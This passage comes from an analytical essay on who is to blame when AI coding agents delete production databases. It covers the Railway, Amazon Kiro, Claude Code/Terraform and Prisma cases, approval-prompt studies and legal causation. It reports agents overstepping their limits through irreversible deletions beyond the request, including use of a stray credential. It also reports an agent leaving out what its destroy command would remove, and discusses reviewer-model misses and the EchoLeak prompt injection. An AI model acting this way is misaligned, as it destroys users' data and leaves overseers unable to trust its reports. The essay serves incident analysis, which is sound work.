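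A smaller case from the following month suggests that the model's part in a failure can be separated from the platform's. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a Railway customer had asked Railway's built-in agent why a database had crashed. The agent suggested that the volume was corrupted, and moved to delete it and create a new one. The customer believed the data was gone. According to an automated support reply based on the customer's screenshots, Railway had only staged the changes for review, and they had since been discarded. Here too an agent proposed deleting a production volume to fix a different problem, but this time the platform didn't carry out the deletion straight away. The comparison is loose, because the two agents may have run on different models and the support reply came from a bot.

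### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway changed the API so that volume deletions sent through it now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, the company made the API change after an agent used a token found on a developer's machine. The API change is the most useful of the repairs because it protects customers even if they have made all the other mistakes described here.

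Railway's response to the token problem was weaker. Abdelwahab promised that Railway would reconsider how it presents the choice of token. In guidance for AI agents from August 2026, Railway recommends the narrowest token that does the job and warns against writing tokens into source code. It tells coding agents on a user's own machine to use Railway's command-line tool. Logging in to that tool saves a session on the machine, so the agent can still reach a credential.

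For agents that work inside a code editor, Railway recommends its MCP server, a connection built for AI tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the server issues short-lived tokens. Crane had warned people against using this server because, he said, it used the same unscoped authorization that had just led to his data loss. Abdelwahab's description contradicts this. But Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that with a fixed set of tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has shared it.

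While the story was in the news, Cooper also promoted Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators block certain actions by other members of a workspace. The two policies available at the end of April restricted public web addresses and public network connections, and neither covered deleting data.

The new protection does not cover volumes that a user wipes, meaning empties without deleting. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a production volume, and was told that deleted volumes have the 48-hour window but wiped ones do not. In August, Railway was still telling customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advising them to export separate copies of their databases.

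## Is it user error when a person gave the agent broad access?

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error". Its engineers had reportedly put the agent to work on a live system themselves, whereas PocketOS's founder could say that his agent had found a key nobody meant it to have.

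### What Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about

The agent was Kiro, which Amazon makes, uses internally and sells to customers. GeekWire relays the newspaper's account, which came from four unnamed people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

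Amazon responded publicly on 20 February, blaming "misconfigured access controls". It said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China, where AWS runs its cloud separately from the rest. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that Cost Explorer had gone down for that entire separate part of AWS, which sounds worse than one region in 39. Quinn helps companies with their AWS bills for a living and writes to amuse, but he has a point about the arithmetic.

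The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that a second event had occurred in another part of Amazon.

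Amazon says it has an internal process for reviewing incidents like this one, but it has not published a review of this outage. The Stack counted roughly one full public post-mortem from AWS per year. So the public evidence consists of conflicting accounts from anonymous employees, who may have wanted to protect colleagues from blame, and from Amazon, which sells the agent.

### Which user made the error

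An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and that in this case "an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of access rights that a person or program takes on to do a job.

This leaves out the most useful facts. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved deleting the environment or someone had changed the default so that Kiro deleted it without asking.

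The words "than expected" also weaken the charge of user error, at least against the engineer. They imply that the role's permissions went beyond the intended access. An engineer who expected a narrower role did not knowingly give Kiro the power to delete a production environment. In a large company, the people who define roles are often not the ones who use them, so the "user" who made the error may have been an administrator who never used Kiro.

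### Whether any tool could have done the same

Amazon's main argument is that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool "(AI powered or not) or manual action". This is probably true. If the role allowed deleting the environment, an engineer or a buggy old script could also have deleted it. The argument shows that the access was dangerous whoever held it, and that Amazon had good reason to narrow it whatever it thought of Kiro.

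But Amazon uses the argument to claim that the AI wasn't at fault, which would require showing that a human engineer was about as likely to delete the environment. If, to use invented numbers, engineers with this role would delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs and the agent once in 500, the same narrower role would stop both, but the agent would still have made the outage twenty times more likely.

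The real numbers might support Amazon. Teams often describe a cloud environment in files so that software can tear it down and rebuild it, and a tired engineer might well choose that repair too. Quinn says Kiro's action was a teardown and replacement of this kind, though he doesn't say how he knows. Amazon could check how often its own engineers, holding similar roles, have deleted production environments to fix a fault, but it has published no such figures.

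Amazon responded with safeguards that included "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. The rule could mean that a colleague reviews who gets a role, which would address the misconfiguration that Amazon blamed. It could also mean that a colleague reviews each change to production. That would address the decision to delete, and imply that Amazon no longer wants one engineer and an agent to make such decisions alone. Neither reading proves that the agent behaved badly, since peer review also catches human mistakes. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

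### Amazon's second statement

In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon published another correction of the Financial Times. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have.

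According to Amazon, the AI tool gave the bad advice. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, in which case the tool only passed it on. Or the page might have shown signs of its age that a person would have noticed but the tool's answer left out. Amazon doesn't say which. It does accept some responsibility here for its own systems, which the Kiro statement obscured by referring to user error.

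An internal document gives further reason for caution about Amazon's account. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw the document, which originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. The deletion could have been a correction or a public relations decision.

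In the Kiro case the engineer's error was letting the tool act, and in the retail case it was acting on the tool's advice. If both are simply user error, it is hard to think of an accident with an AI tool that wouldn't be, since a person always decides at some point to rely on the tool.

### A user who blamed himself

In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the courses, did not dispute that it was user error. "This incident was my fault," he wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the main account of the case.

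Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has already built. He was moving a new website to AWS and decided to add it to the set-up that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and stopped the process. He told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform files from the old computer and pointed Claude to them so it could compare the new resources with the old.

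When Claude unpacked the files, the old state file replaced the current one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command, because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This sounded reasonable to him, so he let it go ahead. But the state file now described the course platform, and Terraform removed the database, the network and the servers. The automated backups were deleted too. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account, and restored it 24 hours later.

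Nolan traces the disaster to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev had caught it and stopped the first run. By the time of the deletion, the missing file was back, and that is why the command targeted the live site.

Grigorev made several of the important decisions. He mixed the two projects against advice, delegated commands he could have run himself, and had never fully tested his backups. He also knew the tool, since he teaches Terraform in his courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

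Grigorev approved the final command, but his approval didn't cover this deletion. He had asked the agent to remove duplicates, and it proposed a neater way to do so. Its message, as he quotes it, named the method but not what it would delete. The message also left out the change of state file, the one fact that made the method dangerous. Terraform can list what it is about to destroy and wait for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes a command with automatic approval switched on. The model went ahead without checking that the targets matched his request.

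Accepting the blame was generous of him, and also practical, because he couldn't change Claude but could change his own setup. He took away the agent's ability to run commands, began reviewing every Terraform plan himself, turned on deletion protection, and set up a nightly test that restores the database from its backup. These are good fixes, but his accepting the blame doesn't establish how much of the failure was the model's fault.

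### A tool that erases what it is given

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Within about ten minutes, all 22 tables had been wiped. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the event to 28 July, relies on one Reddit user's report, as do the other accounts.

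The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. To compare two versions of a structure, older releases of Prisma could replay the project's past changes on a disposable copy called a "shadow database". Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of each run without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma erased the live database and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated set of changes.

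*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, gives the fullest account of the damage. The developer lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated changes didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

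Prisma published its view two days after the incident. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) wrote that such losses "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." This is an unusual admission from a toolmaker, but it also serves Prisma's interests, because the post promotes Prisma 8, which has no shadow database.

The model's error and the tool's hazard are fairly easy to tell apart here. The model put a live database's address in a field meant for a disposable one, even though Prisma's documentation warned that doing so could delete all the data. A careful developer would have stopped at that field. But Prisma had foreseen the mistake well enough to warn about it, and still built a command that erased whatever database it received. If the command had refused to erase a database that held data it hadn't created, or at least asked first, the same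 model error would have produced an error message.

Amazon's argument about "any developer tool" fits this case better than the Kiro case, for which Amazon made it. The mistake here was one wrong value in one field, and people often paste in the wrong address. In the Kiro case, as the newspaper describes it, the agent chose a drastic repair, which requires judging what is worth destroying. Even so, Madden goes too far in treating agent failures as tool failures, because the model chose the command and its target. He also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the credentials from connecting to the database some other way.

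An approval prompt might not have helped much. The command's name suggests a comparison, so a developer who didn't know about shadow databases could have read it carefully and still approved it. The developer also couldn't have made the agent's access read-only, because the job was to repair the database. The agent could have done the same work safely on a separate test copy.

In August 2025, Prisma had already added a narrower protection, a check that recognises popular coding agents and asks for explicit consent before its reset command runs (Prisma, 2025). Reset is meant to erase a database, whereas the command in the July incident erased one as a side effect of a comparison. The accounts of the incident don't give the developer's Prisma version, so it is unclear whether the check was present but didn't apply, or was missing.

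### How people use approval prompts

Blaming the user makes most sense if users normally read what they approve, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many don't. The best-known are the 97% approval rate and the experiment in which most testers accepted a dangerous command. Anthropic's data on settings are just as relevant because they come from people doing their own work. The company reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

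The same data suggest that the prompts may be partly to blame. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a routine command does. Still, they show that people who routinely approve commands can be quite critical when asked about something they can judge.

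Two independent surveys support the same conclusion, though both rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But those are intentions, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't behave that way.

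Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Closely reviewing actions before approving them matters especially for deletions, because reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal a command that has already erased a database.

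Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because the sample was not representative and keen users may differ from others in ways the survey didn't capture. But it gives little reason to expect that another well-publicised disaster will teach users to read approval prompts.

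Experience doesn't seem to make users review more of the agent's actions either. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic usage study from February 2026, new users fully auto-approve about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and the share rises with experience. Some of that increase is probably sensible, since an experienced user may know which tasks are harmless or may run the agent in a sandbox where mistakes do little damage.

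### When the vendor takes over the approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command by default, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's main response was the reviewing model, which does the reviewing in the user's place. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it became the default on several plans in August 2026 and, for interactive sessions, on every plan by mid-November.

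Anthropic says that this has reduced harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. A model also did the grading, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

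If the reviewing model approves a deletion, the user has only accepted a setting, or perhaps never changed it. Responsibility for that approval then shifts towards the vendor, while the user remains responsible for what the agent could access.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how hard it is to read consent. The company tested the reviewing model on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and the model missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the new action. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change to the code has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the change's history.

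Anthropic therefore instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, Grigorev's request to remove duplicates did not authorise the destruction of his course platform, and giving an agent access to a live database does not authorise it to empty the database. Anthropic wrote the standard to decide what software should block, and it would be too strict for deciding blame, because people delegate tasks so that they don't have to specify every step. But a vendor that treats an agent's own choices as unauthorised when deciding what to block would find it hard to argue after an accident that the user had authorised them.

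### When an approval is informed enough

An approval should count heavily against the user when they could tell from the prompt what the action would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. Nearly anyone could tell this from "delete the production database, including its backups". A specialist may be able to tell it from a line of code with a database address in the middle, but the beginners to whom vendors also sell these agents may not. Grigorev had the expertise, but the message he saw lacked the relevant fact.

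The agent's action also has to match what the user approved. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving a request and then seeing the agent do something they didn't expect. More than 60% of their survey respondents said they had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

A user who stops paying attention to approval requests is careless, even if the requests are tedious. But the vendor shares responsibility if it shows people dozens of harmless requests an hour and knows from its own tests that they are less likely to refuse a dangerous one after fifty. It designed the prompts in a way that made carelessness likely, so it can't treat the fifty-first approval as a considered decision.

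Blanket approvals are harder to judge. One argument for holding users responsible is that they chose convenience, often after a blunt warning. For example, the Claude Code option that skips all permission checks has "dangerously" in its name. Someone who turns it on while the agent is connected to a live database has risked other people's data, and it is a poor defence that they didn't approve the specific command.

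A user who gives an agent broad access accepts a risk without knowing how large it is. The size of the risk depends on how often the model attempts something destructive, which few users can measure. If a vendor said its agent was safe to leave running, and the agent is more destructive than the vendor knew or disclosed, the user consented based on bad information.

Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", and most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

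Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and show more clearly whether an action can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An investigator could apply the same advice after an accident by checking what the prompt showed and how many prompts came before it, as well as the record that the person clicked "yes".

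Amazon could settle much of the argument over the Kiro outage by disclosing whether Kiro asked before it deleted anything, what the request said, and whether the engineer knew how much the role allowed. If the engineer read a clear request to delete a live environment and agreed, "user error" fairly describes that decision, though it wouldn't explain why Kiro proposed the deletion.

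## What does it mean to call one layer the cause?

Amazon called the Kiro outage user error, while many reports of similar accidents blame the AI. Both can be right, because a deletion usually has several causes, and people tend to call one of them "the cause" to suit their own purposes. Lawyers have long separated the factual question of whether something contributed to a harm from the question of who should be held responsible for it. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) traces much legal confusion to using the word "cause" for both questions.

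### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the usual legal test for factual causation is whether the harm would have happened without the thing in question. If not, that thing is a but-for cause.

When the ticket company's agent emptied the customers table, the loss depended on three things: the model requested a command that deleted the whole table, the scaffold ran the command without checking it, and the agent's key had write access to production. A narrower command would have spared the real customers, a check could have blocked the command, and a read-only key would have made the database refuse it. All three are therefore but-for causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. The but-for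 test can't rank the causes, because removing any one of them would prevent the loss.

It can also be hard to apply. In the encyclopedia's example, a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the boat's life preserver, but nobody can be sure that the crew would have thrown it in time. The same doubt applies to a missing approval prompt, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. If the ticket company's engineer would have approved the deletion unread, a prompt would have made no difference, but a rule blocking all deletions would have stopped it. An investigator who reports a missing check therefore has to specify which one.

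The model's part is also uncertain because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, so there may only be a probability that another model would have acted differently. Courts sometimes deal with such uncertainty by asking whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. By that standard, a model prone to reckless deletions contributed to the risk, even if nobody can show that a more careful one would have left the table intact that day.

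Another variation is to ask whether the faulty aspect of an act made a difference, instead of the whole act. The loss at PocketOS depended on the token's power to delete storage. The token also reached the whole account, but that extra reach made no difference to this loss if a narrower project token could have deleted the volume too.

Finally, the test counts too many things as causes. The encyclopedia notes that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. The ticket company's loss also depended on the engineer coming to work that morning. An investigator who lists only three causes has left out thousands of others that nobody would think of changing.

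### Dividing the loss into shares

The Shapley value assigns a percentage to each of several causes. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that its original purpose was to divide money fairly among producers who had earned it together. Calculating it involves adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the outcome changes when each factor joins. A factor's share is the average of the changes it makes across all the orders.

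Three factors can be added in six different orders. In the ticket company's case, the loss occurs only when all three are present, so in each order the last factor added is assigned the whole loss. Each factor is last in two of the six orders, so its average share of the loss is one third.

The method sensibly gives a share of zero to any factor that contributes nothing to the outcome. If the folder also held an expired key, that key's share would be zero. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the same property for its own measure, which is based on the Shapley value.

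But we can't tell from the one-third figure whom to correct. It depends only on the loss having needed all three factors. It would be the same whether the model produced such a command once in ten requests or once in a million, and whether narrowing the key's permissions took a minute or a year.

The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the factors. Suppose the scaffold lacked both a rule against deletions and an approval prompt, and either would have saved the table. If the investigator lists them separately, there are four factors instead of three, and each gets a quarter. The scaffold's total rises from a third to a half, even though the incident is the same.

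Chockler and Halpern proposed another measure, adapted in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), in which a party's score depends on the size of the cause it belongs to. Each of the ticket company's three factors is a complete cause by itself, so each would score 1 instead of one third. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* acknowledges that the number may have no meaning in itself and may only be useful for ranking causes. Both measures rank the three factors equally here.

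### When two keys would each have been enough

Now suppose the folder held two keys with write access to production. The agent used one, and would have used the other if the first had been missing. Removing either key alone would not have prevented the loss, so by the but-for test neither was a cause. An investigator who removed them one at a time might conclude that permissions had nothing to do with the loss, even though removing both would have prevented it.

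Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of two or more causes would have been enough to produce it. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint, describes simulated payment agents that lost money after messages between financial systems went missing or arrived late. Sharma planted the faults, so the true causes were known. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of them, while searching for the smallest group of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so every rerun was exact. A real coding agent would be harder to test, but repairing one fault at a time would fail there too, because the remaining fault would still be enough to cause the failure.

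Strangely, the Shapley value reduces the share for permissions from a third to a sixth because the company left a second production key accessible. The command, the missing check and the two keys can join in 24 possible orders. A key makes the difference only if it joins after the command and the missing check but before the other key, which happens in two orders. Each key therefore gets one twelfth, for a combined sixth, and the command and the missing check get five twelfths each.

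The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the legal scholar Richard Wright offered a different test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the harm. Mackie's version is called INUS (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set) and Wright's is called NESS (a necessary element of a sufficient set). In the ticket company's case, the wrong command, the missing check and the first key were together enough to empty the table. The other two were not enough without the first key, so the first key is a cause regardless of what else was in the folder.

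The second key doesn't pass this test, because no request ever carried it and so it didn't complete any set of conditions that actually existed. The encyclopedia gives the example of two fires approaching a house. If one burns the house down before the other arrives, the later fire isn't a cause, because it has no house to burn. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a special case of this approach that works only when there is no overdetermination.

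Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the but-for test but allowed it to be applied under altered circumstances. If two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone could burn down the forest, each match is a cause because the fire would depend on it if the other arsonist had stayed at home. Halpern and Pearl restricted which alterations count, since otherwise almost anything could qualify as a cause.

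Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter. It allows an investigator to hold other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. In his example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. In the ticket company's case, if the investigator holds fixed the fact that no request carried the second key, the table survives without the first key, so the first key was a cause. Removing the second key changes nothing, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed.

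This answer requires knowing which key the request carried. If the investigator knows only that both were in the folder, then under the 2015 definition the two keys together are a cause and each one is only part of it. The earlier definition would count each key as a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the chosen description an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which description is better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that the choice of description makes judgments about particular causes partly subjective.

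Sharma's experiment shows how much the choice of what to vary can matter. One method could vary only the agent's own steps, so it could not identify a lost message as the cause. It attributed the failure to the agent in every episode where the infrastructure was at fault. Similarly, an investigation that compares models but never varies the permissions cannot identify the permissions as the cause.

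Correctly identifying what caused a failure isn't enough to decide what to repair. The second key didn't cause this loss, but if the company revokes only the first, the next bad command can use the second.

### How people pick one cause

In ordinary speech, people usually name the contributing condition that seems most significant as the cause. They use different rules to choose it, which can lead to different answers from the same facts.

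Suppose an administrator had put the production key in the development folder, against the ticket company's written policy. The scaffold's vendor could have added a confirmation step for deletions in a day. The engineer had watched the agent overwrite a test table the week before, but still typed "tidy up the customers table" and went to lunch. The model then requested the command that emptied the table.

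An investigator who looks for a departure from the norm will name the administrator, who broke a rule. Halpern discusses a formal version of this idea, in which the investigator ignores alternatives less normal than what actually happened. It would have been more normal for the administrator to follow the policy, so the investigator considers that alternative. But "normal" can also mean usual. If half the company's developers kept production keys in their folders, and the model almost never deleted a whole table, the delete command would be the unusual event.

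If we call the layer that was easiest to control the cause, we would blame the vendor, who could have protected every customer with a day of work. This rule suits people who want to prevent the next accident, such as the legal economists described in the encyclopedia, who see liability mainly as a way to give people incentives to avoid harm. But the answer depends on who is asking, because the ticket company can't rewrite the vendor's scaffold but can remove a key from a folder in a minute.

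The engineer looks most at fault if we judge by who could have foreseen the loss, because they had seen a milder version of it a week earlier. The vendor may have foreseen it too, if its tests had shown the agent deleting more than users asked. Foreseeability is therefore a poor way to identify a single culprit when several parties had warnings.

The model was the last to act before the loss. Sharma says incident reviews start with a reflex to blame the final irreversible step, and tested that reflex as a method for assigning fault. It was right in all 180 episodes where the agent was at fault and wrong in every episode where the infrastructure was at fault.

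Anglo-American law is much more cautious about blaming the last actor. According to the encyclopedia, a later human act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility only if the later person acted voluntarily and was seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm or being reckless about it. Negligence isn't enough, so an engineer's careless approval of the deletion wouldn't relieve the administrator. A language model isn't a human actor, but a natural event can also relieve the earlier wrongdoer, though only if it was freakish. After the Replit and PocketOS incidents, it would be hard to call an agent's deletion freakish. This reading isn't based on any court ruling about a coding agent, but it suggests that "the AI did it" would be a weak defence for the people who set the AI up.

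Applying the four rules gives four different causes, even though the facts are not in dispute. Much of the argument over PocketOS was likewise about which rule to apply. Headline writers who blamed a rogue agent chose the last actor, while critics who said the founder should have known better relied on foreseeability. Amazon appealed to a norm when it said an engineer's role was broader than expected, which also drew attention away from Kiro. When a company names one cause, readers can ask which rule it used and whether another would have been less favorable to it.

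### The case against a single root cause

Many safety researchers think it is a mistake to search for one cause. James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished the final unsafe act from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers left in place long before. The administrator's key would be a latent condition, harmless until the agent ran a bad command.

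Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, similarly argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain flaws and that a serious accident needs several of them together. Picking out one as the root cause therefore satisfies a wish for blame more than it explains the accident. Hindsight makes this worse, because the warning signs look far more obvious to people who know the outcome than they did at the time.

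The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further, arguing that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because nobody has adequately controlled how the components interact. The PocketOS case comes close to this. Railway's interface carried out a valid request immediately, as designed, and the token gave access to everything a token of its type was supposed to. Ezell and colleagues give an example from inside a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company later wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

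The practical objection to this is that someone must still be told what to change. If the finding is only that "the system failed", nobody has a specific task, and each company can wait for the others to act. That finding can also suit whichever party could have made the easiest repair. Railway gave its customers a 48-hour delay on deletions by changing one route into its service.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Reason and Leveson both wanted investigations to end in specific changes, but they objected to stopping at the first plausible cause, which is usually a mistake by whoever was closest to the accident. An inquiry can name several causes and still give each party a specific task. Regulators haven't always made clear which kind of inquiry they want. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI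 called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not described how companies should do it.

### A framework for sorting the factors

Ezell and colleagues' framework, published in August 2025, adapts this tradition to AI agents. It is based on the kind of classification that aviation investigators use, which covers causes from an organisation's processes down to the pilot's error. It sorts an incident's causes into three groups.

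System factors are choices in the agent's development that stay the same wherever people use it. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular task and setting, such as an unclear request, bad information or more access to tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request. These errors come closest in time to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of system and contextual factors.

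The ticket company's accident fits the framework as follows.

| What contributed to the loss | Layer or party | Group in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training that left the model too ready to delete | Model | System factor |
| The choice to empty the table when a narrow deletion would do | Model | Cognitive error |
| No check before the command ran | Scaffold | System factor |
| A key with write access to production | Permissions | Contextual factor |
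| The request to "tidy up" | User | Contextual factor |
| A deletion that took effect at once | Platform | Contextual factor |

The groups don't match the layers. The model appears twice, because its training and its mistake are separate entries, and it shares the system group with the scaffold. An investigator who reports only "a system factor" hasn't said whether the model's developer or the scaffold's vendor should act. Separating training from mistakes is still useful, because it discourages the assumption that a bad command proves bad training. An unclear request or missing information might have led a well-trained model to produce the same command.

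Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate. Their example is an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. It is part of the system, but it also expresses a goal that comes from the task. They advise putting a factor in whichever group best helps to identify a correction, and possibly in both.

Coding agents also blur the line between system and contextual factors. A missing check on deletions is a system factor if the vendor never built one, because every customer lacks it. If the vendor built one and the ticket company switched it off, the gap exists only in that company's set-up and looks contextual. Permissions can be either kind of factor too. PocketOS's stray token was particular to PocketOS, but the shared database was part of Replit's product. Calling both cases "excessive tool access" would hide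 that Replit's customers, unlike PocketOS, had no say in the matter.

The framework also doesn't establish how much each factor contributed. Ezell and colleagues describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, which an investigator then has to check. They apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The scaffold had failed to filter the instructions or stop the data from leaving, and the attacker's email was the contextual factor. They couldn't determine which error the model made because the public advisories left out the necessary details. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized the commands as malicious and followed them anyway.

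## What records does an inquiry need, and can the agent's own explanation be trusted?

Ezell and colleagues lacked the logs they needed to explain EchoLeak. Similarly, people who read about the Replit and PocketOS incidents can see what each agent wrote about itself afterwards, but not the trace needed to check it.

### The records and who holds them

No single party has everything. For an accident like the ticket company's, the records would usually be spread out as follows.

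| Record | Usual holder | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to the model and its output, at every step | Model developer, agent vendor | Whether a rule was in the prompt when the model requested the command |
| System prompt in use that day | Agent vendor | Which standing rules the vendor supplied |
| Scaffold logs and version | Agent vendor, or the user's own machine | Which checks ran, who or what approved the command, what the scaffold cut from the conversation |
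| Tool definitions | Agent vendor or the tool's author | What the prompt told the model about each tool |
| The credential's reach at the time | User's organisation, platform | What the agent could have done |
| Audit log | Platform | Which request arrived, when, and with which credential |
| State of the data before and after | Platform, user's organisation | What the command destroyed |

Ezell and colleagues have a longer table that links each record to the kinds of cause it can reveal. It links the model's reasoning text and actions to all three of their groups (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors), but it doesn't link prompts to cognitive errors. That seems too narrow for a coding agent, because an investigator has to check that the prompt contained a warning before concluding that the model overlooked it.

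They also want developers to record how an agent got access to each tool, such as through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account the agent created for itself. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would need to extend this list to include a key the agent found in a file.

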